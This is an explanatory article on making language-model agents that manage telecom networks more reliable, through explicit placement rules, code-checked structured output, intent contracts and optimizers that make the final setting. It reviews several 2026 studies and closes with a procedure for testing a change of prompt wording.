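| Remedy | What the model still interprets | What code settles | Error that can remain |
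|---|---|---|---|
| More explicit wording | The request and every rule in the prompt | Nothing new | The model skips or misapplies a rule |
| Structured output checked by code | The request and any preference among valid options | Format, permitted values, feasibility | A valid site that the operator did not want |
| Optimizer makes the final choice | The request and the importance of each goal | The final setting, within hard limits | The best answer to the wrong problem |

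### One placement instruction, rewritten

An invented replacement for the 6G study's "acceptable" instruction could read:

1. Consider only sites whose latency to the service's sector is at most 10 milliseconds for URLLC, 50 for eMBB and 1,000 for mMTC. If the request states a stricter limit, use that.
2. Skip any site at 85% load or more, even if it is the cheapest.
3. Among the remaining sites, choose the cheapest type: regional first, then metropolitan, then edge.
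4. If two sites of that type remain, choose the one with the lower load.
5. If no site remains, do not place the service. Ask the operator.

The cost order is partly a guess, because Jiang and colleagues describe edge sites as expensive but give no price for the metropolitan hub. Applied to their published latencies and loads, the rules give these placements:

| Service | Sites within the limit | Placement |
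|---|---|---|
| Stadium video stream (eMBB) | All four | Regional, 35 ms |
| Stadium e-sports (URLLC) | Stadium edge, metropolitan hub | Hub, 8 ms |
| Factory augmented reality (URLLC) | Factory edge, metropolitan hub | Hub, 10 ms |
| Highway patrol video (eMBB) | All four | Regional, 50 ms |
| Rural ambulance (URLLC) | None | Ask the operator |

The model no longer has to infer whether the operator favours regional sites or merely allows them, how much latency is "moderate", or what to do when the regional site is full.

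The model still has to decide whether a request counts as URLLC or eMBB, and whether "as fast as possible" is a stricter limit. The rules also don't specify whether the 85% includes the new service's own load. For borderline requests, the operator could state how bad a wrong placement would be compared with asking a question. This information helped some models decide when to ask.

The rules also depend on small words. Changing "at most" to "below" would move the augmented-reality service to the factory edge and the patrol video to the metropolitan hub. The rules also don't cover every case. No site is within 10 milliseconds of the ambulance in the rural sector, yet the 6G agent's placement there matched the experts' perfectly, so the experts must have accepted a slower site. Under Rule 5, the ambulance would instead wait for an answer. An operator who wants to use the fastest available site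 in an emergency has to add that exception.

### Automatic rewriting and the 132,000 prompts

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make prompts less sensitive to rewording. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and had a model write ten variants of each. The variants included paraphrases, changes of style, vaguer wording, irrelevant background and typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 100.

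Instructions with higher average scores also varied less in score between versions (R² = 0.70). The paper calls this a scaling law, but the scoring scale may produce part of the pattern, because eleven scores that average 98 out of 100 have less room to differ than eleven that average 70.

The prompts that scored well and varied little contained more technical terms and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues therefore built an agent that adds both to a prompt, and tested it on 2,000 samples from each of six kinds of task. On code generation, the standard deviation of a measure called ROUGE-L fell from 3.24 to 1.92, or by 40.7%. The paper describes this as a fall in variance, but variance is the square of the standard deviation and fell by about 65%. ROUGE-L measures how much of its wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so it does not show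 whether the code works. The scores from the judging model are more informative:

| Task | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Health questions | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Answers became more consistent in every task, but on average they got worse in health and creative writing.

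In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt asks for a Python function that sorts a list, and the improved prompt names a particular algorithm, QuickSort. Some of the added consistency therefore comes from the rewriter making a choice that the user had left open. This could do harm in an agent that manages systems. If a rewriter turned "regional placement is acceptable" into "select the node with the lowest latency", the agent's placements would be very consistent but wrong.

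Xie and colleagues tested no agents, tools or changing system states, and used only one model to answer the prompts, so the 40.7% figure doesn't transfer to agents that manage systems. Exact terms and explicit directions could still plausibly make a placement agent's decisions more consistent, but the operator has to supply the preference the prompt leaves out.

The benefit of rewriting also depends on the model. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) had a model reorganise prompts containing 8 to 20 instructions, merge overlapping instructions and state which should take priority in a conflict. This raised the share of instructions followed by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed the most instructions before the prompts were rewritten.

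### A contract between the model and the network

Rules as precise as the five above can move from the prompt into a short program. The model then only has to output the sector, the service type and any stated limit. *ORION* (2026), a system for managing radio networks, divides the work similarly. Its model fills in the fields of a request, leaves unmentioned fields empty, and labels the service as eMBB, URLLC or mMTC. Code computes the policy, but it would still treat the service wrongly if the label were wrong.

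Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, add a second model and a formal record of the request, called a contract. Their system adjusts the capacity of network slices. A request such as "decrease downlink throughput by 20% in 5 minutes" passes through five stages:

1. A small model extracts the goal, the slice and the amount into fixed fields.
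2. A larger model compares those fields with the whole conversation. If it finds an error, the first model corrects only the faulty fields.
3. A contract generator records the slice, the goal, the target value and the control method that the network may use.
4. Code converts the percentage into a throughput target and compares it with the cell's past performance. An infeasible request goes no further.
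5. Control software adjusts the slice's share of radio resources to hold the target.

In a simulated network, a slice was carrying about 22 megabits per second. The code set a target of 18, and the controller held the slice at that rate.

On 500 test requests, the contract system translated 499 correctly, compared with 484 for an earlier system that sent the model's output straight to the network. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the contract may not explain all of it, because the earlier system used only the larger model and had no second model to review its work. The contract system was slower on the simplest requests, taking 11.8 seconds instead of 8.5, but faster on requests that needed three or more rounds.

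The earlier system's 16 errors included both badly formatted commands and valid policies that did not match the request. A format check catches only the first kind. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that forcing Qwen3-8B to follow a fixed format for tool calls raised the share of correctly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Models that already used the right format did not improve.

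In the contract system, a language model checks the meaning at stage 2. Code can establish that a target is infeasible, but not that the operator meant a different slice. The test requests varied mainly in slice names, numbers and sentence structure, so the 99.8% success rate is weak evidence about how the system handles words such as "prefer".

A second demonstration shows that valid contracts can still produce an unintended result when combined. An operator limited slice 1 for ten minutes and, two minutes later, asked for a cut on slice 2. According to Bimo and colleagues, the second policy replaced the first, which had eight minutes left to run, although the operator had not asked to lift the limit on slice 1.

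Systems also differ in how they handle an invalid proposal. *Validated Intent Compilation for Constrained Routing in LEO Mega-Constellations* (2026) sends the errors back to the model for repair, and can abstain when its checks don't cover a combination of constraints. *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (2026) discards unsupported operations, moves out-of-range numbers to the nearest permitted value and, if the whole configuration is invalid, restores a default. Moving numbers into range can hide a mistake. For example, if the maximum is 100 and the model writes 500 when the operator meant 50, the network receives 100, which is valid, and nobody learns of the error.

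### An optimizer that makes the final choice

Models can interpret an allocation problem correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) tested two models on dividing a power budget among radio channels. With 90 channels, o4-mini gave a valid answer only about half the time. On smaller problems the models often went slightly over budget, and on larger ones they returned the wrong number of values. Feedback and up to five attempts helped considerably, but conventional algorithms solve the same problem reliably, often in milliseconds.

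Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, leaves that arithmetic to an optimizer. Eight channels share a power budget P, and each can carry at most 2 bits per transmitted symbol. The optimizer adjusts the power of each channel to maximise

w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w₈I₈, with total power no greater than P

where I is the information a channel carries and w is the importance of that channel. A 20-billion-parameter model reads the operator's policy and the state of the channels, then proposes only the weights and the budget. It cannot set the power of any channel directly.

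The code sets negative weights to zero, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and keeps the budget within a fixed range. It then moves only halfway from the old values to the new ones. If a channel's weight is 0.125 and the model proposes 0.5, the weight rises to about 0.31. This halves the immediate effect of a single odd answer, but if the model repeats a misreading, the weight moves 94% of the way to the proposed value after four calls. If the model fails or returns unreadable output, the optimizer continues with the last valid values.

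| Policy | What the model proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total throughput | Equal weights | 13.8 bits, the same as the optimizer alone |
| Prioritise channels 7 and 8 | About half the weight for channel 8, much less for 7 | Both close to 2 bits |
| Use minimal power but keep the total above 10 bits | A budget of about 18 instead of 40 | Close to 10 bits |
| Shut down the three weakest channels | Weights near zero for those three | About 11 bits on the other five |

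The design guarantees only that total power stays within the budget. The 10-bit minimum appeared only in the policy's wording, so the optimizer would not have prevented a total below 10 bits. "Prioritise" also left the model to decide how much priority to give each channel, and it gave channel 8 much more than channel 7. This did no harm because both channels were strong enough to approach their maximum. With weaker channels or a smaller budget, channel 7 might have fallen short of its maximum.

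In another test, the policy was to equalise the channels, and halfway through the run the strong channels became weak and the weak ones strong. The model adjusted the weights at its next call. The final gap between the best and worst channels was 0.22 bits, compared with 0.55 when the weights stayed equal. This 60% reduction shows that the model changed the goal in the right direction, but the comparison favours the model because the equal-weight version was maximising throughput. A program written to equalise the channels would have been a fairer baseline.

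*OmniPlan* (2026), a system for network planning, does not use stated preferences directly as weights, because a quantity measured in large numbers would dominate the result. In the earlier example, the edge site has a latency of 5 milliseconds and a cost of 3, while the regional site has a latency of 25 milliseconds and a cost of 1. If an optimizer minimises the weighted sum of latency and cost, with 80% of the weight on cost, the edge site scores 3.4 and the regional site 5.8, so the optimizer picks the more expensive site. It picks the regional site only when cost has more than about 91% of the weight.

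### Valid settings that reflect a misread preference

Checking that an answer is valid does not catch every bad decision. For the stadium's video stream, a checker would accept the stadium's edge site, the choice that Jiang and colleagues wanted their revised prompt to prevent. A valid answer can also exceed a shared quota or come from an incomplete list of options, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 139 network decision systems.

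Using an optimizer does not help if the model gives it the wrong problem. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn written business problems into code for an optimizer. In one benchmark, code that ran but misrepresented the problem was more common than code that failed. After three rounds of reviewing its own work, the model had corrected 66.7% of the failures but only 21.4% of the misrepresentations, probably because a program that runs produces no error message.

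Code can check a preference only if someone has written it in a form the code can test. If the sites were ranked by cost, for example, code could flag every placement where a cheaper site also qualifies, including the stadium stream's placement at the edge.

### What the remedies cost

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions when a prompt contains more of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in the 6G agent. In Anand and Chattaraj's tests, the share of instructions followed fell from about 96% with one instruction to between 20% and 60% with twenty, depending on the model.

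Part of that drop was unavoidable because the instructions were combined at random and some contradicted each other. The instruction to output JSON, a common structured format, was incompatible with nine others. This supports the 6G paper's warning about over-detailed prompts. It also means adding a fixed output format can break instructions that worked before.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that none of five models followed every rule in a prompt with 80 rules. That standard is strict, and it is appropriate only if every broken rule matters. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of attempts.

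Operators can state only the requirements that the model would otherwise miss. When Yang and colleagues used software to choose which requirements to state, accuracy rose by 3.8% on average and prompts became 41% to 45% shorter. But when the model was updated, accuracy was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on unstated requirements as on stated ones. An operator who removes a rule from the prompt should therefore keep testing whether the model follows it.

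Exact thresholds create sudden changes. A regional site qualifies at 84% load but not at 85%, so two identical services that arrive a minute apart could end up at sites with very different costs. Moving rules into code makes this behaviour predictable but removes judgement that may be useful. A model might avoid a site that is due for maintenance in an hour, while a program considers only the facts it was written to consider. Asking a person about unusual cases is a reasonable compromise for a service that can wait, but the ambulance cannot wait, so it needs a fallback written in advance.

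### Testing a change of wording

A short procedure can show whether a new wording does what its author intended:

1. **Fix the scenarios.** Save each request with its system state, and keep the model and its settings the same. Include close calls and full sites. Write down which placements should change and which should not, and set some scenarios aside unseen.
2. **Repeat the runs.** Run the old and new wordings several times on each remaining scenario.
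3. **Include paraphrases.** Test several rewordings of both versions.
4. **Count changes in both directions.** Record how many scenarios improved and how many got worse, separately for each type of service, and apply a paired test.
5. **Finish on the unseen scenarios.** Choose the final wording first, then run it and the old one on the scenarios set aside. If the results prompt another edit, that edit needs a fresh set.
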